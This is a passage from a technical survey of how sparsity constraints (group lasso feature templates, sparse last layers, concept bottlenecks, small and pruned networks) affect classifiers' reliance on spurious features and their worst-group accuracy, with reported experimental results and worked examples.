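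The proximal step generally has no simple formula when groups overlap. Martins and colleagues divide the groups into sets whose members don't overlap, and process the sets one at a time. Qin and Goldfarb (2012), in *Structured Sparsity via Alternating Direction Methods*, instead give each group its own copy of any weight it shares with other groups. They then shrink the groups separately, while another part of the procedure forces the copies to agree.

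### Training with a budget of templates

With the group lasso, as with the lasso, it is hard to know in advance how many groups a given penalty will leave. Martins and colleagues therefore let the developer state a budget of B groups and adjust the penalty during training to meet it. Their algorithm, the sparseptron, works as follows:

1. Take a training sentence and find the output with the highest score under the current weights. If it is wrong, raise the weights of the correct output's features and lower those of the predicted output's features. This is the gradient step.
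2. After every K sentences (they used K = 1,000), count the groups that have nonzero weights. If there are no more than B, continue training.
3. If there are more than B, rank the groups by norm. Set the threshold halfway between the B-th norm and the next one, and apply the proximal step.
4. After a few passes through the data, discard every feature whose weight is zero. Train the remaining features again without a penalty.

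Here is step 3 with invented norms for four templates, each of which uses the same amount of a budget of two. The second and third norms are 3.2 and 2.0, so the threshold is 2.6, halfway between them.

| Template | Norm before | Norm after | Weights multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current word | 5.0 | 2.4 | 0.48 |
| Current part of speech | 3.2 | 0.6 | 0.19 |
| Previous word | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Word shape | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

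(With unequal prices, the ranking would have to use each norm divided by the group's price to leave exactly two groups.)

These deletions can still be reversed, since only the discarding in step 4 is permanent. If the program makes mistakes that the previous word would help correct, later gradient steps will give the previous-word template nonzero weights again, and it may rank higher in the next round.

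The second template survives but loses four-fifths of its weight, which would make the model less accurate. Retraining without a penalty restores that weight, but it also restores the full weight of any proxy in the selected templates, so the model does worse if the proxy's correlation with the label later reverses.

### Accuracy with fewer templates

Martins and colleagues ran the sparseptron for five passes through the data, followed by ten passes of retraining with MIRA, an established training method for structured prediction. They compared the results with 15 passes of MIRA on all the features. They measured chunking performance with F1, which combines the share of predicted phrases that are correct with the share of true phrases that the model finds.

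The model with all 5.3 million features had an F1 of 93.10. A model limited to 30 of the templates used 389,065 features and had an F1 of 93.59. A budget of 10 templates scored slightly below the full model (92.99), but budgets of 20, 40 and 50 all scored above it. The 93.59 is the best of five results on the test set, so it probably overstates the method's benefit a little. Training also needed less than 7.5% of the memory, because the program never stored most of the features.

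The gains were larger in named entity recognition, the task of finding the names of people, organisations and places in text. These experiments used 452 templates and also included the ordinary lasso at three penalty strengths. The table shows F1 on the test sets.

| Language | All features | Best lasso | 100 templates | 200 templates | 300 templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 74.09 | 74.03 | 73.62 | 75.05 | 73.30 |
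| Dutch | 71.54 | 71.89 | 72.83 | 73.33 | 72.59 |
| English | 79.81 | 79.35 | 80.26 | 81.47 | 80.91 |

The English model with 200 templates had 953,178 features, compared with 8.4 million in the full model and 1.1 million in the best lasso model. Selecting whole templates gave a better score than selecting single features with lasso, at about the same model size.

The dependency parsing experiments used 684 templates and budgets of 200, 300 and 400, on small datasets in Arabic, Danish, Japanese, Slovene, Spanish and Turkish. The main baseline was a simpler method that ranks templates by information gain, which measures how much a template's features reveal about whether a link exists. The parser linked more words to the right head with the group lasso's templates than with the baseline's in every language except Spanish. The group lasso also did slightly better than the coarse-to-fine version.

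The selected templates differed between languages, though templates for the parts of speech between the two linked words were prominent in all six. The Turkish and Slovene parsers used few features based on particular words. Martins and colleagues suggest that such features would overfit in languages with many word forms and little training data. They add that some of these patterns may come from the datasets rather than the languages.

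Dropping word features could make a parser less dependent on the vocabulary of its training texts, which is likely to vary by subject. But if the features were dropped because data was scarce, training on a larger dataset from the same source would probably restore them.

The paper tests accuracy, compactness and ease of interpretation, but not reliance on proxies. The sparse models may have scored higher only because they learned fewer chance patterns, which, unlike proxies, don't recur in new examples from the same source.

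Martins and colleagues, Mao and Tsang, and Vieira and colleagues all tested each model on sentences from the same dataset as its training sentences. For chunking, both the training and the test sentences came from the *Wall Street Journal*. A test on text from another domain, such as training on newspapers and testing on medical records, would be more informative, but none of them reports one.

The English entity results weakly suggest that the discarded templates did not mainly hold features that work only on familiar articles. Every model did worse on the test set than on the development set, which suggests that the two sets differ in some way. The drop was 4.1 points for the full model, 4.0 for the best lasso model and 4.4 for the model with 200 templates. If the discarded templates had mainly held such features, the sparse models should have lost less. However, the two sets were not designed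 to measure this, and in Spanish and Dutch the test scores were higher than the development scores.

### Removing a suspect template

Templates make a model easier to inspect, because a person can read the names of 30 templates but not 389,065 weights. Someone who suspects that a template is spurious can remove all of it, or increase its penalty so that the model includes it only if the training data supports it more strongly.

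Group sparsity works as a defence only if the spurious feature has a group to itself. In Wang and Culotta's study of Kindle reviews, classifiers learned to treat the word "free" as a sign of a complaint. In a model built from templates, "free" would be one of thousands of features in the "current word" template. Nobody could spot the problem from the template's name, and dropping the template would also remove "boring" and every other useful word, whereas the lasso can drop a single word.

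Other templates mix core and spurious information more subtly. Suppose an entity recogniser learns from news reports that begin with a place name in capitals, such as "LONDON". Capitals at the start of these reports are a good sign of a location, but in online comments they may only show emphasis. The features for capital letters also help to identify ordinary names, so dropping their template would remove core information along with the proxy. A developer could create a separate template for words in capitals at the start of an article, but only after noticing the problem, and could then delete those features without using a sparsity penalty.

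Templates can also duplicate each other. If a developer removes "current word" but leaves "current and next word", the model can recover much of the same information from the pairs. The coarse-to-fine groups help if the developer places every combination below its parts, because deleting the group for the current word then deletes all the combinations that contain it. The loss of accuracy may be small, since these groups did only slightly worse than separate ones in the parsing experiments.

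### The effect of group size

The penalty coefficient on each group influences which groups stay in the model. If all coefficients are equal, large templates have an advantage, because thousands of small chance correlations can add up to a large norm. Martins and colleagues correct for this by setting each coefficient to the base-2 logarithm of the number of features in the group, so a group of 4 features has a coefficient of 2 and a group of 1,024 has a coefficient of 10.

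This correction can favour a compact proxy over core information spread across a large group. With the squared-error loss of the previous section and standardised features that are uncorrelated with each other, a group enters the model when the norm of its correlations with the label exceeds λ times its weight in the penalty, where λ is the overall strength of the penalty. Suppose the proxy belongs to a group of 4 features and has a correlation of 0.5 with the label, while the other three have none. The core group has 1,024 features, each with a correlation of 0.02.

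norm of the proxy group's correlations: 0.5

norm of the core group's correlations: 0.02 × √1,024 = 0.64

The core group predicts the label better, explaining 41% of its variance (0.64²) compared with 25% for the proxy group. With equal penalty weights, the core group would enter the model first as λ decreases. With the logarithmic penalty weights, the proxy group enters when λ falls below 0.5/2 = 0.25, and the core group enters only when λ falls below 0.64/10 = 0.064. Between these values, the model uses the proxy group alone. The same happens in the previous section's example of many weak core features, although here the core group as a whole is strong.

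Some experimental evidence supports the effect of size. *Learning Dynamic Feature Selection for Fast Sequential Prediction* (2015) compared three ways of ranking templates for part-of-speech tagging, one of them the group lasso in the set-up of Martins and colleagues. The group lasso chose small templates too early, while group orthogonal matching pursuit, a greedy method, chose large ones too early because it overfitted the training data. A wrapper method, which trains models with different templates and compares their performance, produced the best ranking. These experiments were about speed and accuracy, so they support the claim about small groups but not the further claim about proxies.

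### Redundant templates and spurious ones

Mao and Tsang make a strong claim for template selection, which is that developers can add whatever templates they like and leave the training procedure to sort them out. They use a penalty closely related to the group lasso, half the square of the summed norms:

penalty = ½(‖u₁‖ + ‖u₂‖ + … + ‖u_M‖)²

Their procedure learns each template's importance together with the weights of its features. They tested it on Chinese word segmentation, the task of finding word boundaries in text written without spaces. They trained each model once with a basic set of templates and once with that set plus seven templates for pairs of nearby characters. Most of the seven were likely to be redundant.

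On a corpus from the City University of Hong Kong, the extra templates reduced the F1 of a standard model with a squared penalty from 94.2 to 92.7. A lasso version of the same model fell from 93.5 to 92.9. Mao and Tsang's model rose from 94.7 to 94.8, and its score held steady or improved slightly on the other three corpora. In Dutch entity recognition, its test F1 was 67.06, compared with 62.53 for the best alternative. In Danish dependency parsing, with 568 templates, it linked barely more words correctly than a standard parser (86.86% against 86.79%), but it parsed 32.6% of sentences entirely correctly, compared with 30.1%.

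These results are evidence that the method can ignore redundant templates, but not that it can ignore spurious ones. A redundant template adds little information that the others lack, so the method can give it a low weight without making more training errors. A spurious template reduces training errors, so the method would give it a high weight.

On all four segmentation corpora, Mao and Tsang's model had the highest recall on words that also occurred in the training data. They don't report recall on new words, where a model that relied too heavily on familiar character sequences would do badly.

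Their results also show that a template's importance depends on which other templates are present. On one corpus, the template for the current character and the two after it was important in the basic set but unimportant once the seven pair templates were added. Someone reading the learned weights could therefore wrongly conclude that a template is uninformative because other templates supply the same information.

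Other selection methods measure accuracy directly. *Integrative Semantic Dependency Parsing via Efficient Large-scale Feature Selection* (2014) describes a greedy procedure for a parser that identifies relations of meaning between words. The procedure alternates between adding feature templates that improve the model and removing those that make it worse, and it measures a template's importance by the resulting change in F1. A proxy will look important by this measure whenever the evaluation data contains the same correlation as the training data.

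### Budgets for each input

The budgets described so far apply to the whole model. Dynamic feature selection instead limits how many templates the program uses for each input, mainly to save time. *Learning Dynamic Feature Selection for Fast Sequential Prediction* puts the templates in a fixed order, and the program adds their contributions to the score one at a time until the leading label is ahead by a chosen margin. The program may therefore use only the first few templates for an easy word but all of them for a difficult one. The paper reports that this makes both tagging and parsing significantly faster.

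This kind of budget is closer to a cap on activations than to a cap on weights, since every template remains in the model. It could increase reliance on a proxy. Suppose the program stops once one label leads by 2, and a proxy in the first template puts the wrong label ahead by 2.5. The program stops after that template and chooses the wrong label. The remaining templates favour the right label by 4, so the full model would have chosen it by a margin of 1.5. Strong proxies are likely to come early, because the order reflects how useful each template is on data like the training data.

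He, Daumé and Eisner developed a related method for dependency parsing in 2013. As Vieira and colleagues describe this line of work, the parser adds features in stages and rules out some candidate outputs after each stage. A proxy among the early features could therefore lead the parser to rule out the correct link before it has computed the features that support that link.

Vieira and colleagues chose a fixed budget for the whole model, again for speed. Their part-of-speech taggers have features for sequences of tags, such as a noun followed by a verb. With 17 possible tags there are 4,913 sequences of three, and the running time is roughly proportional to the number of sequences the model has to track. Their groups form a tree, in which each group contains all the longer sequences that begin with a given shorter one. If the penalty sets a group to zero, the tagger no longer needs to track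 that beginning.

In all five languages tested, a model that tracked at most 850 sequences was not significantly less accurate than one that tracked all 4,913. In Hindi, 85 were enough. The Hindi tagger with 85 sequences uses the previous tag only if it is a noun, a proper noun, a verb or an adposition (a word such as "in" or "of"). Its accuracy was 96.22%, compared with 96.21% for the full model.

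The group penalty in these taggers covers only the features for tag sequences. The features for words, their spelling and the words around them have an ordinary squared penalty. A tagger can therefore use very few tag-sequence features and still rely on any number of spurious word features.

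## Sparse last layers on deep classifiers

A deep classifier learns its own features, whereas the taggers and parsers of the previous section use features that people wrote. The layers before the last one, together called the feature extractor, turn an image or a text into a list of numbers, the features. The last layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum of these features. ResNet-50, a standard image network, computes 2,048 features, so its last layer has about two million weights for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

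Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, replaced this dense layer with a sparse one. They kept the feature extractor unchanged, so the two layers use the same features and differ only in their weights. They wanted to make the network easier to debug, since someone who wants to know why it predicts a class can read 20 or 30 features but not 2,048.

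### Refitting the last layer

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the training examples through the network, record the features and standardise them.
2. Fit the last layer with the elastic net, starting from a penalty just strong enough to keep every weight at zero.
3. Lower the penalty in small steps to a thousandth of its starting value, beginning each fit from the previous solution. The resulting sequence of layers, from empty to dense, is the regularisation path.
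4. Set aside a tenth of the training data, and choose the sparsest layer whose accuracy on it is no more than 5% below the best on the path.

Existing software was too slow for this. It took nearly 13 hours to compute a path on 50,000 small images, while Wong and colleagues' own program took 33 minutes. Their program computed the path for all of ImageNet in about six hours on one graphics processor.

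As with the lasso, these steps do not favour core features. The elastic net can also select only from features the extractor already computes, and the extractor learned those from data containing the same proxies.

### Accuracy with a few features per class

About 20 features per class were enough for an accurate ImageNet classifier. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the layers that Wong and colleagues selected for their comparisons, both in full and when each layer may use only its largest weights, ten per class for images and five for text. The networks are a ResNet-50 and versions of BERT, an early language model, so the absolute numbers are now mainly of historical interest. Guessing would score 50% on the two comment tasks.

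| Task | Dense | Dense, largest only | Sparse | Sparse, largest only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.03 | 58.46 | 72.24 | 69.78 |
| Places-10 (scenes) | 83.30 | 83.60 | 77.40 | 77.40 |
| Film review sentiment | 91.51 | 53.10 | 90.37 | 90.37 |
| Toxic comments | 83.33 | 55.35 | 82.47 | 82.33 |
| Insulting comments | 72.72 | 50.00 | 77.14 | 75.80 |

Sparsity cost less than two points on ImageNet and almost six on Places-10, while accuracy on insults rose.

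The columns for the largest weights answer an obvious objection, that a person could simply read the top of the dense list. On film reviews, the dense layer's five largest features alone do little better than chance, while all the others without them reach 91.28%. Someone who read only those five would learn about features that the classifier hardly needs. One of the top three features for positive sentiment in fact responded to negative words. In the sparse layer, the five largest features do all the work. (Places-10 is an exception, since the dense layer's top ten were sufficient there too.)

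Wong and colleagues also tested whether people understood the sparse layer better than the dense one. They showed online workers five features that a model used for an ImageNet class, with their weights, but didn't tell them the class. Each feature was represented by synthetic pictures that strongly activate it. The workers then had to pick which of three photographs the model gave the highest probability for that class. They were right in 63% of cases with the sparse layer and 36% with the dense layer, compared with 33% for guessing. The sparse layer also led to more correct answers when the right photograph showed a different kind of object (57% against 31%).

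That experiment used a network trained to withstand deliberately misleading images, because its features are easier to visualize. With the sparse layer, which used about 39 features per class, the network was only 57.65% accurate. Part of the gap also arises because five features are a much larger share of 39 than of 2,048, though the same is true for someone debugging a real classifier.

### The toxicity classifiers

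The clearest test of how a sparse layer affects reliance on a proxy uses two BERT models that detect toxic comments. Toxic-BERT performed well, but researchers later found that it treated mentions of identity groups as evidence of toxicity. Its developers gave its successor, Debiased-BERT, extra training to reduce this bias.

To interpret the features, Wong and colleagues estimated how much each word raised a feature's value in each sentence containing it, averaged the estimates across sentences, and displayed the top 30 words as a word cloud. In Toxic-BERT with a sparse layer, 27% of the words in the clouds for toxicity were terms for nationalities, religions and sexual identities that are not toxic in themselves. In the dense layer, such terms made up only 7.5% of the words even for the ten features with the largest weights, which made the bias much harder to see. Researchers had originally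 measured the bias by collecting labels for the identity groups mentioned in comments.

In Debiased-BERT, identity terms no longer appeared as evidence of toxicity, but they made up 43% of the words in the word clouds for features that indicated a harmless comment. The extra training had reversed the effect of these words instead of teaching the model to ignore them.

Wong and colleagues confirmed this by adding an identity term to the end of toxic sentences that Debiased-BERT with a sparse layer had classified correctly. Adding "christianity" changed the prediction to non-toxic for 74.4% of them. With the original dense layer, the model classified 62.2% of the same edited sentences as non-toxic.

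So the dense model had the same flaw, and the sparse layer had not reduced it. The sparse model was probably more sensitive to the word. It had classified all the sentences as toxic before the edit, but the dense model may have already classified some of them as non-toxic, in which case the word changed its prediction for fewer than 62.2%. The percentages may overstate the effect in both models, though. In the three examples that the paper prints, the toxicity score was 0.51 or 0.52 before the edit and 0.45 to 0.49 after it, with the threshold at 0.5. The edit would presumably be less likely to change the prediction for a comment with a much higher score.

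This case is good evidence for only one of the two claims for sparsity, that it makes reliance easier to see. The constraint exposed a proxy that the debiasing had reversed and that was hard to find in the dense layer, but it did nothing to remove the model's reliance on that proxy.

Another experiment suggests that a sparse layer can make a model easier to mislead. Wong and colleagues chose a feature that the sentiment classifier used, and replaced a word that raised the feature's value with one that lowered it, such as "likable" with "irritating". This reversed the predicted sentiment 73.1% of the time with the sparse layer and 52.2% with the dense one. The difference is unsurprising, because when a model uses fewer features, each contributes more to the score. A reversed prediction is correct here, since the sentence has become more negative, but relying so heavily on one feature would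 be harmful if that feature were a proxy.

### Spurious patterns in ImageNet

Image features have no word clouds, so Wong and colleagues asked workers to describe them. Photographs of one class have many things in common, and a worker could easily name the wrong one. The workers therefore saw photographs from two classes, such as marimbas and ice lollies, that strongly activated a feature the classes shared. They said whether all the images shared a pattern, described it, and judged whether it belonged to the objects or to their surroundings. The experiment covered 1,000 pairs of classes for each type of layer on a standard ResNet-50.

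Workers could identify the pattern in 20% more cases when the features came from the sparse layer. They also judged a smaller fraction of the sparse layer's patterns to be spurious. This is the only result in the paper suggesting that the elastic net may have dropped some background features. But the fraction covers only patterns that workers recognised, and it is weak evidence of how much the classifier relies on spurious features, because one background feature with a large weight can affect predictions more than several with small weights.

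Editing the images gives more direct evidence. The workers had found that a chain-link fence counted towards "ballplayer" and water towards "snorkel". When Wong and colleagues pasted these patterns into pictures of other things, they could consistently change the sparse model's prediction to the associated class, but the dense model's prediction changed only in some cases. The workers had found the patterns by inspecting the sparse layer, which biases the comparison against the sparse model. Still, the test gives no evidence that the sparse model relied less on proxies.

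For more than 30% of the images the sparse model misclassified, setting a single feature to zero would have corrected the prediction. When workers saw a picture of that feature beside the misclassified image, they said the two matched in 71% of cases, compared with 17% for a random feature. The pattern was usually in the image, and the model gave it too much weight. In one case the pattern was a red tip, which the model apparently treated as evidence for maracas. To correct this error, Wong and colleagues suggest adding training images of maracas without red tips.

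### Deleting a named feature

The quickest repair is to set the feature's weight to zero, but this has to be done class by class because a feature can be spurious for one class and core for another. In *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022) had workers label the five most important features for each ImageNet class in one network. The workers labelled 4,370 class-feature pairs as core and 630 as spurious. One feature, which seems to detect mountains, was spurious for the Alpine ibex, the marmot and the ski but core for the valley and the volcano. Setting only its weight for the ibex to zero avoids the damage to the volcano class that removing it from the whole network would cause.

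Deleting spurious features can also leave the classifier with little evidence for a class. For 15 classes, all five features were spurious. Some proxies are also useful when the object is hard to see. Singla and colleagues give the example of a matchstick hidden by the glare of its flame.

Neuhaus and colleagues delete combinations of features instead of single ones. Their human reviewers had found 322 spurious combinations, such as the bird feeder for "hummingbird". To obtain these combinations, they multiply each feature by its weight for the class, which gives that feature's contribution to the class score. They then apply principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which data varies most, to the contributions for all the class's training images. The score becomes

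score of class k = constant + α₁(x) + α₂(x) + … + αₙ(x)

where αⱼ(x) is the contribution of component j, measured relative to the average training image of the class. Their repair, SpuFix, replaces αⱼ(x) with zero whenever component j is spurious and αⱼ(x) is positive. A bird feeder can then no longer raise the "hummingbird" score above what the component contributes for an average hummingbird photograph.

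Suppose a classifier gives a picture of bees on a feeder a score of 10 for "hummingbird" and 8 for "bee", and the feeder component contributes 4 of the 10 (these numbers are invented). SpuFix removes those 4 points, so the "hummingbird" score falls to 6 and the prediction becomes "bee".

The method needs no retraining and transfers to other networks without another human review. For each spurious component, Neuhaus and colleagues look for the direction in the new network's contributions that has the highest correlation with it across the same training images, then cut off that direction's positive part in the same way.

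Spurious ImageNet, a dataset built to measure this effect, has 75 photographs for each of 100 spurious features. Two people confirmed that each photograph shows the feature but no object of the associated class, and at least two of four classifiers had mistaken each photograph for that class. The measure is the probability that a test image of the class gets a higher score for that class than one of these photographs, averaged over the 100 classes. A model that ignored the spurious features should reach 1.

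| Network | Accuracy before and after | Spurious ImageNet before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50, used to find the features | 57.4%, 56.8% | 0.630, 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8%, 84.8% | 0.803, 0.819 |
| VOLO-D5 | 87.1%, 87.1% | 0.882, 0.907 |
| ConvNeXt-L, first trained on ImageNet-21k | 87.0%, 87.0% | 0.910, 0.913 |
| EVA-G, first trained on other large datasets | 89.8%, 89.8% | 0.919, 0.925 |

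SpuFix helped most in the network where the reviewers had found the spurious features. The gains in other networks were small but came with almost no loss of accuracy. Some of the accuracy that the ResNet-50 lost had come from the spurious features. In several test images of the class "puck", for example, cropping had removed the puck, and the original network had recognised the class from the surroundings.

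Better training data helped more than deletion. ImageNet-21k is a larger dataset with separate classes for bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus, so networks trained on it learn to distinguish them from hummingbirds, flagpoles and koalas. Pretraining on it raised ConvNeXt-L's score from 0.803 to 0.910, while SpuFix raised it only to 0.819.

None of these networks had a sparse last layer, so deletion does not require sparsity. A sparse layer is only one way to produce a list short enough for people to review.

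### Concept-bottleneck models

A concept-bottleneck model is designed to have features that people can interpret. It first scores the image on a list of concepts, such as "beak" or "lake". Its last layer, which is usually sparse and linear, then predicts the class from those scores. Some versions use phrases as concepts and score them with CLIP, a model that measures how well a text fits an image. Others learn typical image patches and use those as concepts.

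In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) asked six people to delete the concepts that looked spurious from two kinds of model: Post-hoc CBM, whose concepts were phrases, and PIP-Net, whose concepts were patches. The study used Waterbirds and MetaShift, another image benchmark with a known proxy. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent.

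| Model and dataset | Original | After deletion | Deletion and ordinary retraining | Deletion and CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | 25.8 | 13.9 | 33.2 | 51.9 |
| Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift | 84.5 | 73.9 | 84.4 | 89.3 |
| PIP-Net, Waterbirds | 71.9 | 74.4 | 72.5 | 79.4 |
| PIP-Net, MetaShift | 52.4 | 55.0 | 53.3 | 57.3 |

Deletion alone helped PIP-Net slightly and made Post-hoc CBM considerably worse. Enouen and Galhotra suspect this is because Post-hoc CBM had only about 10 to 30 concepts, while PIP-Net had 100 to 200. With so few, Post-hoc CBM may have ignored useful bird features in favour of the background, and so had little left to use once the background concepts were deleted. If they are right, a tight limit on concepts makes a proxy easy to find, but removing it harms the model's performance. However, the two models differ in many other ways, and Post-hoc CBM's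 results varied between sessions, with a standard deviation of about 16 points on Waterbirds after deletion.

Ordinary retraining on the same data brought in substitutes. The top concepts for landbirds included "forest" and "tree" before deletion and "bamboo" afterwards. This is the weakness of short lists noted in the discussion of correlated features. After someone deletes one proxy, the model can still lower its training loss by relying on another.

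Enouen and Galhotra's method, CBDebug, deals with this by changing the training data. It uses the scores of the deleted concepts to estimate how strongly each training image shows the proxy. It then gives more weight to unusual combinations, such as a waterbird without water, and blends images of the deleted concepts into more typical examples. For Post-hoc CBM on Waterbirds, reweighting accounted for most of the improvement, reaching 55.6% without blending. The method still needed the readable list to identify which correlation to break.

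The pattern was more extreme when a language model, rather than a person, chose the deletions. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 2.5% after deletion and rose to 58.3% with CBDebug.

### Sparsity without deletion

The original models in that study show that a classifier can use a short, readable list of concepts and still rely heavily on a proxy. On Waterbirds, Post-hoc CBM classified only about a quarter of the worst subpopulation correctly. Enouen and Galhotra did not fit a dense layer to the same concepts for comparison, so their results do not show whether sparsity reduced or increased this reliance.

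Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026), in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, varied the sparsity limit. On Waterbirds, a sparse linear layer reached 54.2% with an average of three concepts per class, 57.5% with five and 67.8% with ten. These figures are the average of the accuracies on the two kinds of bird, not worst-group accuracy. The standard test set splits each kind of bird equally between land and water backgrounds, so a classifier that used only the background would score 50%, only slightly below the layer with three concepts.

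The improvement from three concepts to ten fits the earlier example with many weak core features, in which a tighter budget increased reliance on the proxy. It would also fit if three concepts were too few to recognise a bird by any means. Accuracy on pictures with the usual backgrounds would help decide between the two explanations, but Bénard and colleagues do not report it. The number of concepts was clearly not the only factor, since their own model, which combines concepts through decision trees instead of a weighted sum, reached 69.2% with only three.

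*Elastic Representation* reports that penalties on the learned features gave better worst-group accuracy than weight decay on the last layer, which shrinks weights without setting a limit. This is indirect evidence that constraining the last layer is a poor way to reduce reliance on a proxy that the feature extractor has already learned.

Concept names can also mislead readers because a concept's score may carry information about other concepts, a problem known as leakage. Bénard and colleagues tested for leakage by adding decoy concepts made from distorted, noisy copies of the real concept scores. With five concepts per class on Waterbirds, 78% of the concepts selected by the sparse linear layer were decoys, compared with none for the tree-based model. The decoys contained no information of their own, but the linear layer could use them to approximate curved relationships between the real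 concepts and the label.

The same thing happens with ordinary concepts. In a linear model for satellite images, again with five concepts per class, "streetlights and road signs" counted as evidence for the class "Sea & Lake". A reviewer would be right to suspect this, but could not tell from the concept's name what its score measured.

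## Model size, pruning and worst-group accuracy

A developer can limit the number of parameters in a network instead of the number of features, either by training a small network or by deleting weights from a large one. Neither method targets particular features, because no single parameter represents the background of a picture or the shape of a bird. In 2020 two groups of researchers published results that seem to conflict. Small networks did better than large ones on the worst subpopulation, but pruned networks did worse than unpruned ones.

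### Small and large networks

Models large enough to fit every training example are called overparameterised, and their average accuracy often keeps improving as they grow. Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested whether accuracy on rare subpopulations also keeps improving. They trained models of many sizes on CelebA and Waterbirds and recorded worst-group error, which is 100% minus worst-group accuracy.

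They also upweighted the small subpopulations by dividing each example's loss by its subpopulation's share of the training data. The loss on an image from a subpopulation with 1% of the data is then multiplied by 100, and all four subpopulations have equal total weight. This weighting requires a label for the proxy on every training image.

For CelebA they varied the width of a ten-layer network from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds they computed up to 10,000 random combinations of the features from a fixed, pretrained network and fitted a last layer to those combinations.

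| Model, trained with upweighting | Worst-group error in training | Worst-group error on test images |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, width 1 | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA, overparameterised | 0% | Over 60% |
| Waterbirds, 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds, overparameterised | 0% | 42.4% at best |

Average error moved the other way and fell as the models grew.

Without upweighting, worst-group error was high at every model size, staying above 50% on CelebA and around 44% on Waterbirds. A small model was therefore a defence only when combined with upweighting, which requires subpopulation labels.

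### The memorisation argument

The large models classified every rare training image correctly but failed on new images of the same kind. They had memorised the rare images by fitting details peculiar to each one. Sagawa and colleagues propose that training tends towards solutions that memorise as few examples as possible.

An invented example shows why this favours a proxy. Suppose the background matches the label in 950 of 1,000 training images of birds. The bird's shape gives the right label in only 80% of images in every subpopulation, because some birds are blurred or partly hidden. A large model that uses the background has to memorise 50 images, while one that uses the shape has to memorise 200. A small model can't memorise, so it uses whichever feature gives the lower training error, which depends on how the training examples are weighted.

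| Training data | Small model's error with background, with shape | Images a large model must memorise with background, with shape |
|---|---|---|
| All images, equal weights | 5%, 20% | 50, 200 |
| All images, rare ones upweighted | 50%, 20% | 50, 200 |
| 100 images, 25 from each subpopulation | 50%, 20% | 50, 20 |

Upweighting raises the error of predicting from the background alone to 50%, because the background is wrong for two of the four subpopulations, which now carry half the weight. It does not help the large model, whose training error is zero under any weighting. If a linear model can fit every example, training it without a penalty leads to exactly the same classifier with or without the weights.

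The last row shows the remedy Sagawa and colleagues used, which was to discard images at random from the larger subpopulations until all four were the same size. This left 3.4% of the CelebA training data. A large network trained on this remainder, with no limit on parameters, had the best worst-group error on CelebA, 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the small network trained on all the data. Average error was about the same, at 11.1% for the large network and 11.3% for the small one. On the balanced data, larger models had lower worst-group and average error.

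They proved a version of the argument for a linear model with one core feature, one proxy and many noise features, which the model can use to memorise. If several sets of weights fit all the training examples with the same margin, training leads to the set with the smallest sum of squares, ‖w‖². Each memorised example adds to that sum. With n training examples, of which m are exceptions to the proxy, and noise features of total variance σ²,

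using the proxy but not the core feature: ‖w‖² can be as low as a + b × m/σ²

using the core feature but not the proxy: ‖w‖² is at least c × n/σ²

where a, b and c are constants. The proxy costs less when m is much smaller than n. Under the theorem's conditions, worst-group error is at least two-thirds with enough noise features, while an upweighted model with no noise features can have an error below a quarter. The smaller model still has the proxy as one of its two features. Removing the noise features took away its capacity to memorise, and upweighting then made reliance on the proxy expensive.

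The argument requires a large majority that follows the proxy, and a proxy that is less noisy than the core feature. In simulations with a 90% majority and a core feature much noisier than the proxy, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the large ones levelled off at about 55%. Large models did better than small ones when the subpopulations were equal in size or the proxy was noisy enough. The theorem assumes a majority of at least 99.95%, far above the 95% in Waterbirds, so it illustrates the mechanism more than it predicts what happens on that dataset. Sagawa and colleagues also point out that a network may use a proxy for a different reason, for example because the core feature, though accurate, is complicated to compute.

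A strong squared penalty on the weights had much the same effect as using a small model. It kept large models trained with upweighting from reaching zero training error and lowered their worst-group error, but it did not help without upweighting. Since this penalty sets no weights to zero, sparsity seems unnecessary for this improvement.

### Pruning and rare subpopulations

Magnitude pruning deletes the weights closest to zero, a few at a time during training, while the remaining weights adjust. People use it mainly to save memory and computation. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) examined what networks lose when they are pruned. They trained 30 networks at each of several pruning levels to separate the effect of pruning from chance differences between training runs.

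On ImageNet, deleting 90% of the weights reduced overall accuracy from 76.68% to 72.60%. Accuracy relative to the overall average changed significantly for 637 of the 1,000 classes, compared with 372 classes when 70% of the weights were deleted and 68 when 30% were deleted. About 50 classes would pass the significance threshold by chance, so the effect of deleting 30% was probably small. Some classes gained relative to the average, but the typical loss was much larger than the typical gain.

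Hooker and colleagues also identified the images for which the pruned networks' most common prediction differed from that of the unpruned networks. They asked 85 people to describe a sample of 1,230 images, half of them from this set. About 20% of the affected images had a wrong or inadequate label and 44% required a fine distinction between similar classes, compared with 9% of the other images in each case. Much of pruning's effect on ImageNet was therefore on ambiguous images, so these results provide little evidence about proxies.

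CelebA gives more direct evidence because its proxy is known. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) pruned networks that classify hair as blond or not. Removing 95% of the weights reduced accuracy only from 94.73% to 93.39%. The table gives error rates averaged over ten networks.

| Error | Unpruned | 95% pruned | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond men classified as not blond | 62.65% | 67.92% | 8% |
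| Blond women classified as not blond | 19.09% | 26.78% | 40% |
| Other men classified as blond | 0.93% | 1.39% | 50% |
| Other women classified as blond | 4.12% | 4.39% | 6% |

The paper concludes that compression amplifies bias against underrepresented subpopulations. It emphasises the bottom two rows, where the rate rose by half for men and hardly at all for women, but the rise for men was less than half a percentage point. In the top two rows, the rate rose more for women than for men in both relative and absolute terms (7.7 points against 5.3), although blond women make up 14% of the training set and blond men only 0.85%.

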